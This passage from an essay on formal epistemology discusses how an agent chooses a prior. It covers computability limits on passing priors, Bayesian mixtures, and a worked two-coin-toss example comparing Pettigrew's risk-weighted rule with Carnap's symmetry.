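There is always a prior that passes, because an agent can be certain of a single sequence that her program never lists. Lopez-Wild also offers a proof that there is always a computable one, but the proof doesn't account for possible dead ends among the remaining sequences, and the result fails for some lists. Suppose every stage is the same region, which contains every sequence a program could print but not every possible sequence. A passing prior must give this region probability zero. If the prior were computable, a program could keep picking a next bit with positive probability and so print a sequence outside the region, which is impossible.

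An agent who can't choose among the surviving priors can combine them in a Bayesian mixture, with the usual guarantee of convergence. She still has to pick the weights, and Lopez-Wild acknowledges that subjective and objective Bayesians will disagree about those as they did about the original prior. Zaffora Blando proved that computable agents who share enough judgments about which sequences are random will come to agree, but a single list can contain far too few of these judgments. For example, certainty that the coin is fair and certainty that it lands heads 80% of the time both pass the slower test above, but two agents with these priors would never agree, however many tosses they saw. The procedure is best seen as a way for an agent to find out what she already thinks.

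### Two tosses under two standards

A small problem makes it easier to compare what these standards allow. An agent is about to see two coin tosses and needs a prior over the four possible results, HH, HT, TH and TT.

Suppose she follows Pettigrew's rule and is fairly bold, with weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6 from the best case to the worst. She measures error by summing the squared errors of her four credences. If she gives each result 1/4, her error is 0.75 whatever happens. If she gives two results 1/3 each and the others 1/6 each, her error is 0.61 when one of her favourites comes up and 0.94 otherwise. With her weights, the second option averages 0.72, which is less than 0.75, so she prefers it. (A risk-neutral agent would weight the four cases equally, get 0.78, and keep the even split.) The rule lets her favour any two of the four results, so six priors tie for best.

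| Results she favours | Heads first | Heads second, after heads | Heads second, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH and TT | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| HT and TH | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| HH and HT | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| TH and TT | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| HH and TH | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| HT and TT | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first row agrees with Laplace's rule, and the second row is anti-inductive. In the other four rows, the first toss does not affect her prediction of the second toss.

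The requirement that credences approach observed frequencies excludes none of the six rows, because it restricts only the limit. An agent could start with any row and switch to Laplace's rule from the third toss. Over an unlimited series of tosses, the requirement excludes the sequence-uniform prior, but Pettigrew's rule requires a cautious agent to use that prior for any finite number of tosses. A bold agent who accepted both this requirement and Pettigrew's rule would have to learn eventually, but she could start by learning in the wrong direction and delay improving for as long as she liked.

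Carnap's symmetry would narrow the choice much further. If the order of the tosses doesn't matter, HT and TH must be equally probable, which leaves only the first two rows. If the same symmetry holds for an unlimited series, one head can never make a head on the next toss less probable, which leaves only the first row. She would then expect more of what she had seen, because of a judgment about the order of tosses that doesn't follow from either standard.
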